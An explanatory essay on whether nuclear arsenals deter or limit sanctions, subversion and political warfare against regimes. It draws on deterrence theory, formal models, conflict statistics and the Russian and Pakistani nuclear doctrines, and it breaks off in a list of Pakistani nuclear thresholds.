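# Whether nuclear weapons shield regimes from sanctions, subversion and political warfare

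## What would it mean for nuclear weapons to shield a regime?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They keep them mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an enemy from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Scholars broadly agree that the weapons make a full-scale invasion unlikely, but disagree about whether they also protect the people in charge from hostile acts short of invasion, such as cutting off the country's trade, funding the regime's opponents or broadcasting to its population.

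A regime is the people in charge of a country and the institutions that keep them in power, such as a party leadership and its secret police, or a president and the generals the president depends on. It is distinct from the country itself, which can outlast any number of regimes. Writers on nuclear weapons often treat the two as the same, which makes the weapons look more protective than they may be.

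### How nuclear deterrence works

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on a podcast by the careers-research organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence works by persuading an adversary either that its aim is too difficult or uncertain to pursue, or that the punishment will outweigh the benefit. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by threatening punishment.

The weapons needed for retaliation have to survive the enemy's first strike, so strategists emphasize second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Governments get it by making their weapons hard to find or destroy. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks, Britain relies entirely on submarines, and the United States has submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's co-author and a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for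 International Peace, said on the same podcast that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that destroyed everything except that submarine would still lose its cities.

Once two states both have a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither can win a nuclear war against the other. This makes their nuclear threats hard to believe. Nobody would believe a government that threatened to answer a hostile radio station with a nuclear strike, because the strike would lead to the destruction of its own country. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a government could instead take steps that raise the danger of a nuclear war starting by chance, and that the side willing to live with more danger would get its way.

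The balance of resolve decides such a contest. The side that cares more about the stake, and so will run the greater risk of nuclear war for it, prevails. Suppose a ruling group thinks losing power would be a tenth as bad as a nuclear war, while a foreign government thinks the benefit of removing the group would be a thousandth as large as the harm from the war. The ruling group should then accept a risk of war of up to 10% to stay in power, and the foreign government a risk of up to 0.1% to remove it. In a confrontation that both believe carries a 1% risk, the foreign government backs down, even if it is much richer or better armed.

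The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the effect of greater resolve depends on how much nuclear danger a given kind of pressure creates, which discussions of resolve tend to skip. If the foreign government picks a form of pressure that carries a one-in-a-million risk of nuclear war, it can go ahead, and the ruling group's greater resolve makes no difference unless the group can raise the risk. The danger is fairly clear in a war between armies. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, told Brailovska (2026), in *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, that the most likely path to nuclear use has been a conventional war that goes badly for a nuclear-armed government. The danger from freezing a bank account is much less clear. Some theorists go further and argue that when all-out nuclear war is reliably deterred, lesser conflict becomes safer to start, which they call the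 stability-instability paradox.

The side defending the status quo usually has more resolve. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on four recent books about nuclear strategy, cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons help states to deter others but not to force changes on them, largely because defenders care more. This seems to favour a regime that only wants to keep things as they are, but the essay also quotes the strategist Richard Betts on how often the two sides disagree about who is defending. A government that has broadcast into a neighbouring country for twenty years may see the broadcasts as normal, while the neighbour's rulers may see them as a continuing attack.

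### From broadcasts to invasion

In May 1948 George Kennan, who directed policy planning at the US State Department, proposed that the United States organise this kind of pressure properly. His *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* (Kennan, 1948) defined political warfare as "the employment of all the means at a nation's command, short of war", in pursuit of national objectives. Its examples of open means were alliances, economic measures such as the Marshall Plan (American aid for rebuilding Western Europe) and "white" propaganda, whose source is public. The hidden means were support for friendly groups abroad, "black" psychological warfare, which disguises its source, and encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states.

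An earlier draft, *The Inauguration of Organized Political Warfare* (Kennan, 1948), dated 30 April, describes the hidden side more openly. It proposes that the government give money and guidance to private American organisations, which would pass them on to resistance movements behind the Iron Curtain, so that nobody could prove official responsibility. This is covert action in the usual sense, an operation abroad whose sponsor intends to stay hidden or be able to deny its role.

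Kennan's definition of political warfare is broad enough to include the Marshall Plan, which gave money to friendly countries. Subversion is a narrower term. Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth define it as "hostile, unwanted action" within a rival's borders that aims to weaken its authority or alter its policies, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *A Measure Short of War*, their 2025 history of the practice. Their publisher's summary, in Oxford University Press' *Subversion* (2025), describes it as domestic interference to undermine or manipulate a rival. Trade sanctions easily fit Kennan's definition but fit the definition of subversion less well, since they operate mostly at the border.

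The pressures that a regime can face run roughly in this order:

1. Open broadcasting and public criticism, directed at the population or at officials.
2. Sanctions, meaning restrictions on trade, finance, technology or travel. They range from a travel ban on a few officials to cutting a whole economy off from foreign banks.
3. Influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what people believe or do, often with a concealed source. A newspaper that secretly belongs to a foreign government is an old example.
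4. Covert support for opponents, such as money or advice for parties, unions and exiles.
5. Sabotage, and arms for an underground resistance.
6. A sponsored coup, in which a foreign government helps one part of the regime (usually officers) to remove the rest.
7. Open attack, from air strikes on the leadership up to invasion.

The order reflects how much force the foreign government uses and how directly it targets the regime's hold on power. Suffering doesn't necessarily follow the same order, since broad sanctions can hurt far more people than a failed coup. A campaign can also skip steps.

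The largest difference is between the last item and the rest. In every earlier item, up to and including a sponsored coup, the regime's own citizens or officials finally bring it down. Foreigners may have paid or encouraged them, but there is no invading army to target, and a regime cannot use nuclear missiles on its own capital.

### The regime and the country

Pakistan is a clear example of a ruler losing power while the country is unharmed. On 12 October 1999 the army removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, after he tried to dismiss its commander, Pervez Musharraf. Less than a year and a half earlier, Sharif had ordered Pakistan's first nuclear tests. There was almost no bloodshed, and Pakistan kept its borders, its army and its arsenal. The arsenal did not protect Sharif, because the army that removed him also controlled it. This was a domestic quarrel, but a coup with a foreign sponsor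 could have looked much the same to Sharif.

A regime can also survive the loss of its leaders. On the first day of the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces struck about 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett 2026) describes the two countries' intelligence on the whereabouts of Iranian leaders as unprecedented. The attacks killed many senior figures, but the structure of government survived. Removing a ruler and removing a regime are therefore different tasks, and a state may succeed at only one of them.

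Rulers have good reason to blur the difference between a state's survival and a regime's. In March 2026 Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, said that world events showed "the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace", meaning nuclear weapons. In the same DW report, the South Korean scholar Yang Moo-jin described Pyongyang's argument as one about the regime's survival. Kim's wording is more flattering because it makes the safety of his family and the safety of 26 million North Koreans sound like one thing. An invasion would threaten both, but a palace coup might remove the family and leave most of the population no worse off.

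### Three senses of "shield"

Nuclear weapons could protect a regime by deterring sanctions, subversion or political warfare against it, by limiting their scale, or by reducing their effect. Testing each possibility requires a different kind of evidence.

Deterring the attempt means making a rival drop a hostile step that it would otherwise have taken. The best evidence would come from inside the rival's government and show clearly that officials had a plan, argued over it, and rejected it because they feared nuclear war. The case would be stronger if the same government took the same step, at about the same time, against a regime that had no nuclear weapons. Memoirs are weaker evidence than they seem, because American presidents have claimed successes for nuclear threats that they never made. The analyst also has to say exactly which step the weapons were supposed to deter. HCSS's *Dancing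 in the Dark* (2023), a guide to assessing deterrence from a Dutch research centre, puts failure to do this first among seven common mistakes.

A subtler effect is to limit the scale of a rival's actions. The rival goes ahead, but does less, moves more slowly, or takes more trouble to hide its role. Evidence for this would be records of officials rejecting particular measures for nuclear reasons. But governments also hold back for other reasons. A coalition that sanctions a country's banks while still buying its oil may simply be worried about petrol prices. Kastner and Wohlforth argue that great powers have often held back from subverting their equals, but they attribute this to fear of damaged reputations as well as fear of escalation. And Kennan was recommending deniable operations and measures short of war in the spring of 1948, more than a year before the Soviet Union tested its first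 nuclear weapon. Soviet nuclear retaliation cannot have been the reason for that caution, so later restraint towards a nuclear-armed rival is not, by itself, evidence that the rival's weapons caused it.

Blunting the result means that the rival applies its pressure and the regime withstands it better because it has nuclear weapons. The help would have to be indirect, since a warhead cannot pay soldiers or find plotters. Officers who are sure that no foreign army will support a revolt may decide that changing sides is too dangerous, and rulers who are sure of it may repress their opponents more freely. One could test this by comparing regimes under similar pressure, with and without nuclear weapons, and allowing for differences in their police, revenues and foreign friends. Testimony from insiders about why they stayed loyal would be better evidence. Survival alone is weak evidence, because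 Iran's regime, which had enriched uranium but no bomb, survived a bombing campaign.

These effects can occur separately. Nuclear weapons could fail to deter or limit foreign sanctions and still help a regime survive.

### Why the absence of an attack proves little

In *Dilemmas of Deterrence*, in Diplomatic Courier, the political scientist Joseph Nye uses a joke to show how hard it is to tell whether deterrence has worked. If he puts a "No Elephants" sign on his front door and there are no elephants in the house, has the sign deterred them? The house would have no elephants in it whether the sign had worked or no elephant had ever thought of coming.

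Nobody has invaded North Korea since it became a nuclear power. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, offers two reasons why the United States would not attack it as it attacked Iran. The first is that North Korea can retaliate with nuclear missiles against American bases in Japan and South Korea, and has missiles that put the American mainland at risk. The second is that Kim's leadership is firmly entrenched, whereas the attack on Iran rested partly on a belief that killing the leaders could set off a popular uprising. Either reason might be enough on its own, so the absence of an invasion does not show how much the weapons protect the regime.

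Counting only the crises, where a threat was made and somebody either backed down or did not, misleads in the opposite direction from counting quiet years. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) points out that challengers choose which crises to enter, partly by how hard they expect the defender to resist. A challenger that goes ahead against a defender who looks very likely to fight must want its prize badly. Threats in such crises will therefore fail rather often, even though they are among the most believable, while the less determined challengers whom the defender deterred never appear in the data.

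Counting peaceful years tends to overstate the protection nuclear weapons provide, while counting crises tends to understate it. Studies of regimes have a further problem, because rulers who fear overthrow have an especially strong motive to build the bomb. If nuclear-armed regimes face more subversion than others, this may only be because they had more enemies to begin with.

### The main positions

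Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that nuclear weapons limit how far any serious coercion can go, because a rival that threatens something as vital as the regime's survival risks nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States, which has only limited leverage over the issues Russia cares about most, even though its economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's.

Sceptics such as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose book is one of four reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?*, accept that nuclear weapons make major war less likely but find that states otherwise compete much as they did before 1945. This suggests that the weapons protect a regime from armies but from little else. Pauly's remark to Brailovska that deterrence has failed to prevent plenty of violence in the nuclear age is consistent with this view.

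*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* sets out a third view, that a state with a large lead in AI might get around nuclear weapons through persuasion and a series of small, deniable steps that never quite justify a nuclear response. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this is possible, but that the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states is, to put it generously, "extremely mixed".

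## Why might weapons that deter invasion fail to deter lesser pressure?

The best-known reason to expect a mixed record comes from a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder wrote about the military balance in Europe, but his argument needs only small changes to cover sanctions and subversion.

### The stability-instability paradox

The Japanese defence scholar Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, reconstructs Snyder's reasoning in roughly these steps:

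1. Two rivals both have second-strike capability.
2. Neither will therefore use its strategic nuclear weapons in answer to anything less than a nuclear attack, because doing so would be suicide.
3. Each knows this about the other, and so discounts any threat to answer a smaller provocation with nuclear weapons.
4. Below the nuclear level the rivals are roughly where they would be if neither had the weapons, and the one with the stronger army can use it.

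Snyder concluded that rivals with a stable nuclear balance "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than if the balance were shaky. This idea is now called the stability-instability paradox, though Kroenig and Trager (2015) note in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that Snyder never used the name. They trace a clear statement of the idea to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956.

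The argument alarmed Western strategists, who assumed that the Soviet bloc would win a conventional war in Europe. NATO had relied on an American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, and as the Soviet arsenal grew, this became a threat to commit suicide. The invasion never came, and Kurita notes that scholars still disagree about why, and even about whether Moscow wanted to invade. Many Americans believed at the time that their nuclear weapons had helped to prevent it. If they were right, Snyder's logic is too strong. Robert Jervis, whose work in the 1980s did much to develop the paradox, came to doubt it for a related reason. According to *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021), he thought that an attacker could never be sure of keeping the situation under control.

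Snyder's argument does not fit South Asia, where Pakistan has supported insurgents in Indian-controlled Kashmir although India has a much larger army. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur, whose work Kurita discusses, pointed out that Snyder's logic would make this policy reckless, because if nuclear war were out of the question, India could hit back with its army whenever it liked. Pakistan's policy makes sense only if a large war might well turn nuclear, so that India hesitates to start one.

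Writers use the same name for both arguments, although Snyder's depends on nuclear escalation being unlikely and Kapur's depends on it being a real possibility. In Snyder's version, a regime's nuclear weapons do little to stop foreigners from subverting it, while in Kapur's they help the regime subvert its neighbours, who will be afraid to respond with an army. But Kurita argues that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when it is meant to deter a reply in proportion to the original provocation, so a regime that sends saboteurs abroad may well face sabotage at home.

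### A threat that leaves something to chance

The opposing argument starts from Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, in which governments can exploit the danger of a nuclear war starting by chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* illustrates this with two people at the edge of a cliff. If one threatens to drag both over, the other has no reason to believe it. But if one starts leaping about near the edge, a gust of wind could kill them both, so the other has good reason to give in.

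Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, lists ways a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone planning it. A warning system could malfunction, and in wartime officers are more likely to believe a false alarm. Soldiers could misread a map and attack something the other side considers vital. An air force could bomb a communications centre that the enemy also needs for its nuclear weapons, which might make the enemy fear it is about to lose its second strike.

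All of these become more likely the longer the fighting goes on, and Schram builds a formal model around this. Let n be the rate at which a war turns nuclear by accident, and p the defender's chance of winning the conventional fight. The war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant. This rate is lowest when the two armies are evenly matched. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

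n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

With the invented values n = 0.01 and α = 0.25, an even fight (p = 0.5) has about a 1% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, while a lopsided one (p = 0.9) has about a 0.36% chance because it ends sooner. Finishing quickly can therefore be safer, and Schram uses this to explain why some states in the nuclear age have used more force than expected, such as the Soviet Union when it crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

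On Schelling's view, nuclear weapons limit how far small conflicts can grow. Kurita describes a school of Cold War strategists who thought that even the slightest risk of all-out war would keep the Soviet army at home. The sceptical books reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* also end up supporting the idea that the risk of accidental escalation restrains states. Robert Powell's formal model, which Bailo and Goldsmith summarise, combines this idea with the paradox. A challenger that uses more force is more likely to win if the war stays conventional, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. It will therefore often use some force, but less than it could.

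It is hard to show that nuclear weapons put a ceiling on how far fighting escalates. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, finds such a ceiling in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India used drones and long-range precision weapons, Pakistan aimed at military logistics and avoided large cities, and dozens of people died. Park attributes the low toll to nuclear calculation, but a government that only wanted to punish its neighbour would also order limited strikes.

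Scholars also disagree about why India fought Pakistani troops in Kashmir during the Kargil War of 1999 without sending its army across the line that divides the territory. Kapur quotes India's army chief, V. P. Malik, as saying that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly attributes the restraint mainly to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though he grants that no incontrovertible public statement confirms this. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question.

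Every route to accidental war on Schram's list involves armed forces. The fear of such a war, which Schelling saw as a restraint on states, should therefore do very little to deter sanctions, which can last for decades without causing a false alarm. Arming an underground resistance would carry a risk somewhere between that of sanctions and that of a border war. A regime that wants more protection has to create the risk itself, for instance by putting its nuclear forces on alert.

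### When would nuclear action pay?

Suppose that foreign pressure threatens to bring down a regime, and that its leader is considering some nuclear action to stop it, anything from an alert to an actual strike. A simple model needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that the pressure topples the regime.
- L is the leader's loss if it does.
- r is the chance that the nuclear action brings devastating retaliation.
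- D is the leader's loss from that retaliation.
- s is the chance that the action stops the pressure, if no retaliation follows.

A leader who does nothing can expect to lose qL. A leader who acts loses D with probability r. If no retaliation comes, the action may still fail, with probability 1 − s, and the leader is then back to an expected loss of qL. Acting therefore pays only if

qL > rD + (1 − r)(1 − s)qL,

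which rearranges to

q > (D/L) × r/(r + s − rs).

The table gives some results for invented values.

| Action | L | D | r | s | Pays only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike that may work | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Strike that cannot work | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | never pays |
| Alert | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Alert that rivals mostly ignore | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51% |
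| Alert by a leader with a safe exile | 20 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 32% |
| Strike by a leader who values power above survival | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |

In a simple example, a leader considers losing power exactly as bad as nuclear retaliation, and each counts as a loss of 100. A strike would have a 50% chance of bringing retaliation and, if it did not, a 50% chance of working. Striking makes sense only if the regime is more likely than not to fall otherwise. If the chance of its falling (q) is 50%, the expected loss is 50 from doing nothing and 62.5 from striking. If q is 80%, the expected losses are 80 and 70. An invading army near the capital could easily push q that high, but a sanctions package is very unlikely to.

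A nuclear strike that cannot stop the pressure never benefits this leader, because the danger to the regime remains and the strike adds a 50% chance of annihilation. A strike can therefore make sense against an invasion but not against most lesser pressure, even when both are equally dangerous to the regime, because a nuclear weapon can destroy an invading army but can do little about a boycott by forty governments.

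An alert is much less risky. With a 2% risk of retaliation and a 30% chance of success, it is worthwhile once q is above about 6%. At q = 10%, the expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and about 8.9 from the alert. This is consistent with the study of the Cuban missile crisis by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who draw on Schelling to argue that because threats can go wrong, whoever makes one has reason to make it no larger than necessary.

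Leaders under moderate pressure don't call nuclear alerts all the time, although the 6% figure, taken literally, implies that they should. The most likely explanation is that an alert has much less than a 30% chance of ending sanctions or a propaganda campaign. If the chance is only 2%, q has to exceed 51%. An alert works only if it frightens the foreign government enough to stop, and that government may reasonably guess that the leader does not want a nuclear war either.

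The results also depend on how much a leader stands to lose by losing power. Bailo and Goldsmith argue that North Korea's leaders can credibly claim to see little difference between losing a conventional war with the United States and starting a nuclear one, since the regime would probably survive neither. For them, L may be close to D. A president who could retire comfortably abroad has much less to lose. With L at 20, the even-odds strike is never worthwhile, and an alert is worthwhile only if q is above 32%. An offer of safe exile may therefore reduce the nuclear danger of pushing a leader out.

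Some leaders may value power above survival. If L is 200 and D is 100, a strike with even odds of working is worthwhile once q passes a third. A strike with no chance of working is also worthwhile once q passes a half, because this leader would rather face nuclear retaliation than be deposed. The model covers only whether acting is worthwhile, but deterrence depends on what the rival believes. Outsiders cannot measure a leader's preferences, and a rival that merely suspects that a leader values power above survival may hold back from pressure the leader would have tolerated.

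Leaders do not know how likely outside pressure is to topple the regime, and their estimate depends on the period they consider. Pressure with a 3% chance of toppling the regime each year has about a 46% chance of doing so within twenty years. A leader thinking one year ahead would see no reason for a nuclear alert, while one thinking twenty years ahead would see a strong reason. Slow pressure therefore helps the attacker, because no single year looks like the time to take a stand.

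The model also assumes that one person decides and everybody else obeys. The officers who would have to carry out the order have their own values of L and D, and most of them would lose far less from the ruler's fall than from a nuclear war.

### Testing the paradox on military disputes

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) tested the paradox by counting conflicts between pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. As the paradox predicts, the odds of war were much lower when both had them, but such pairs seemed to take more risks in less intense disputes. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

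Bell and Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus' analysis with the original data and code and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. According to their 2015 article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using what they considered better methods, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

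The increase in low-level conflict that the paradox predicts also disappeared once Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars by then, so nuclear weapons probably don't explain all their later clashes.

Failing to find a significant effect does not show that there is none, especially with so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith's data, which run from 1954 to 2010, include only 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states, and 25 of those pairs had no recorded conflict. On a conflict scale from 0 to 6, India and Pakistan average 3.54, while the next most hostile pair, the United States and China, averages 1.09. Any general finding about nuclear-armed pairs could therefore mostly reflect India and Pakistan.

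Kroenig and Trager asked a narrower question, closer to Snyder's. They studied only pairs of nuclear-armed states and tested whether disputes were more common in pairs they called stable, where each state could reliably hit the other's homeland. Their data cover 624 pair-years (one pair observed for one year) from 1950 to 1992, with 46 militarised disputes. A dispute can be a threat, show or use of force, or a war. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10% of years, compared with 4% for unstable pairs. A gap that large would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand.

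After adjusting for distance, trade, military capabilities and how democratic the states were, Kroenig and Trager estimated that stability raised the chance of a dispute by 952%, from about 0.05% to about 0.5% a year for a hypothetical pair of states that is average in every other respect. These estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals running from almost zero to 0.4% for an unstable pair and from almost zero to 3.4% for a stable pair. The analysis therefore gives much better evidence that the relationship is positive than of how large it is.

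States that expect trouble with each other may build better nuclear forces, so hostility could produce stability rather than the reverse. Kroenig and Trager tried to rule this out by first predicting which pairs of states would become stable, and found that stability still raised the chance of a dispute by roughly 400%. But they based their prediction only on the two states' general power, which is a poor guide to how much they dislike each other. The result also held when they excluded the US-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani pairs, which is the more convincing check.

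Because good comparisons were lacking, Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial one for each of three rivalries by combining other pairs of states. They weighted those pairs so that the combination had about the same history of conflict as the rivals did before both had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the rivals fought more afterwards than the combination did. India and Pakistan did, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The North Korean result rests on only a few years of data.

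Suh (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the targets of military disputes. This is some evidence that nuclear weapons deter attempts against the states that have them, at least armed ones.

All of these studies measure armed conflict, and a trade embargo, a secret payment to an opposition party or a forged news story does not count as a militarised dispute. Applying the results to sanctions and subversion is therefore an inference, and it could overstate or understate how well nuclear weapons deter them. Subversion involves fewer soldiers than a border clash and so less risk of accidental war, which should make it safer. But it can also threaten the rulers' survival, which few border clashes do.

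*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) provides the closest statistical evidence. Atwell and Logan added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast with both researchers, lists covert action, cyber operations, proxy war and military assistance as forms of indirect conflict. The finding is consistent with nuclear weapons pushing rivals into less direct methods, but it could also arise because most nuclear-armed states are large powers with enemies, money and intelligence services.

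### Subversion between nuclear powers

A more direct test is the history of subversion, which Kastner and Wohlforth trace from the Peloponnesian War to the present. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's account of their book, subversion appeals to governments because it is cheap and flexible and lets them avoid choosing between war and peace. Yet Kastner and Wohlforth find that the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe used subversion but also showed restraint, long before nuclear weapons existed.

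Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, which Kastner and Wohlforth treat as a modern case, shows that a very large nuclear arsenal can do little against a small enough provocation. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and arranged their release, while a company in St Petersburg posed as American activists on social media. The United States, which could have destroyed Russia within hours, responded in December 2016 by expelling 35 Russian officials and imposing sanctions.

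The United States clearly failed to deter Russia from trying to interfere in the election, but it is less clear what this implies about regimes in danger. The American system of government would have survived whoever won, so q was close to zero and a nuclear response was never plausible. Russian hackers also probed voting systems in several states, but American investigators found no evidence that they had changed any votes. The hackers may have feared the reaction, or they may have been unable to change votes. Without records from Moscow, nobody can say whether American power limited the scale of the operation.

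European governments have since accused Russia of more violent acts. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway line in Poland that carries supplies towards Ukraine, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed men working for Russian intelligence. *More Russia Sanctions Coming* (Kenyon, 2026) lists several accusations from the following year. In August 2026 Germany said Russia was behind a drone that carried an explosive device close to Ukrainian cargo planes at Leipzig/Halle Airport. Estonia accused Russian intelligence of planning to burn down a drone factory, which Russia denied. In November Denmark expelled a Russian diplomat over an alleged plot to kill a Ukrainian rapper at a concert near Copenhagen.

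These acts are more forceful than stealing emails, but the responses have still been mild. Denmark responded with an expulsion, Estonia decided to close its road crossings with Russia for at least six months, and the European Commission proposed a 22nd package of sanctions. Kapur's version of the paradox would predict this, because in it a nuclear-armed state can do things that might otherwise bring a military reply. But a failed arson plot probably wouldn't start a war between countries without nuclear weapons either.

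The limited damage is weak evidence that Russia was being careful. The bomb at Leipzig failed to go off because of a faulty detonator, and had it exploded, the German government would have faced a much harder decision. Doubt about who did what, and why, also helps to keep responses small, because a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can often find an innocent explanation to accept. When Russian missiles and a drone entered Polish airspace in November 2026, Tusk said the incursion was probably timed to coincide with nearby military exercises, while the US administration called it an accident.

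The European cases have two defects as tests of subversion between nuclear powers. First, Germany, Poland, Estonia and Denmark have no nuclear weapons of their own and depend on a promise that their allies, above all the United States, would defend them. Russia may take that promise less seriously than a threat to retaliate for an attack on American soil. Second, the targets were mostly connected with support for Ukraine, and no government was in danger of falling. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how a nuclear-armed regime would respond to subversion that it believed might succeed.

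## Which threats do nuclear-armed states say they would answer with nuclear weapons?

A state's nuclear threshold is the point at which it would use nuclear weapons. Governments declare part of it in published doctrines and laws, and outsiders must infer the rest. Russia, Pakistan, North Korea and China have all accused foreigners of trying to undermine them from within, so they are the states most likely to threaten a nuclear response to sanctions or subversion. Only Pakistan has come close to doing so explicitly, in a general's conversation with two Italian physicists.

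### Russia

In *The Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014), Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on itself or its allies with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It also reserved the right to use them in response to aggression against Russia with conventional weapons "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy".

Russia issued a separate nuclear policy in June 2020. In CNA's translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), the policy repeats both cases in the same words and adds two narrower conditions: reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and enemy actions against sites whose loss could disrupt Russian nuclear retaliation.

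Putin replaced that policy in November 2024. The official English text of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, whereas the old policy required a threat to the state's existence. The new text also adds a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border as a condition for nuclear use. The sentence that describes nuclear weapons as a means of deterrence no longer includes the word "exclusively".

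The new wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine is looser. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, gives the example of Ukraine seizing Kursk, a Russian border region, which would not come close to threatening Russia's existence but would violate its territorial integrity.

None of this covers sanctions, though. A trade embargo is not aggression with conventional weapons, however much it reduces a state's sovereignty. The same is true of foreign broadcasts, and of labor strikes and demonstrations, even if foreigners have paid for them.

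The clause on nuclear retaliation comes closer to covering pressure short of war. The US Naval War College's translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (Russia Maritime Studies Institute, 2024), uses "a strike" on the relevant sites, but the official English text uses "actions" affecting them, and the Russian noun is just as broad. A cyberattack could therefore qualify if it hit the missile-warning network, but not if it hit a television channel.

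Sanctions come closest to falling under Russia's nuclear doctrine in Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania that gets some of its supplies by rail through Lithuania. The 2024 policy lists ten "military risks" that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise, up from six in 2020. One addition is any attempt to isolate part of Russia's territory, including by blocking vital transport routes. In autumn 2026, according to Telegraf's *Путін дістав ядерну карту*, Moscow sent NATO an informal letter warning that it was ready to use any weapon if the alliance tried to isolate Kaliningrad. Transit through Lithuania continues under strict controls despite EU sanctions, so nobody has tested the warning. Under the policy, a listed risk would have to grow into armed aggression before it could meet the conditions for nuclear use.

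Grajewski reads "sovereignty" much more broadly, to include the regime's stability, economic autonomy, freedom from political interference and control over information. On this reading, the new clause protects the regime as well as the country, but it does not change how the harm has to be done. An air campaign that weakened Putin's hold on power might qualify even if it took no territory, whereas a freeze on bank assets that had the same effect would not. It is unclear whether arming an underground resistance would qualify, since the drafters did not define aggression.

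Russian officials worry a great deal about the pressures that the nuclear clauses leave out. They regard "colour revolutions" (mass protests that unseat governments, such as Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004) as Western operations. TASS, the state news agency, reported that the national security strategy of December 2015 counted foreign efforts to instigate such revolutions among the biggest threats to state security. The next strategy, quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), accuses "unfriendly countries" of exploiting Russia's economic problems to radicalise protest. *The Russian Federation's National Security Strategy of 2021*, an analysis by the Turkish think tank TASAM, concludes that Moscow seems to worry more about internal collapse than about direct military attack.

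Russia's 2014 military doctrine is the most useful evidence because it covers both subversion and nuclear use. Its list of military risks includes foreign subversive operations and "subversive information activities" aimed especially at young Russians, but its clause on nuclear use does not mention subversion. Russia evidently considered subversion a serious problem, but not one to answer with nuclear weapons.

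Schneider (2025) points out in *The Implications of Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine* that Russia has never published its full doctrine, so a secret version could go further than the published one. But a threshold cannot deter rivals who do not know about it.

The Russian political scientist Yuri Baranchik has argued for a nuclear threshold that includes internal breakdown. Soha's *Đâu là mức ngưỡng của nút bấm hạt nhân Nga?* reports his view, taken from a Telegram channel, that a threat to the state's existence could build up gradually. It might arise when outside pressure convinces the public and the elite that the state can no longer protect the country or manage a war. This is a commentator's opinion about a country already at war, but it shows how someone in the Kremlin could reason from unrest to a nuclear decision.

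### Pakistan

Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. The best-known substitute is a passage in a report by two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, who interviewed Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai. Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. According to their report, published in early 2002, Kidwai told them that Pakistan aimed its nuclear weapons only at India, and would use them, if deterrence failed, in four situations:

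- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- India strangles Pakistan economically.
- India destabilises Pakistan politically, or creates large-scale subversion inside it.

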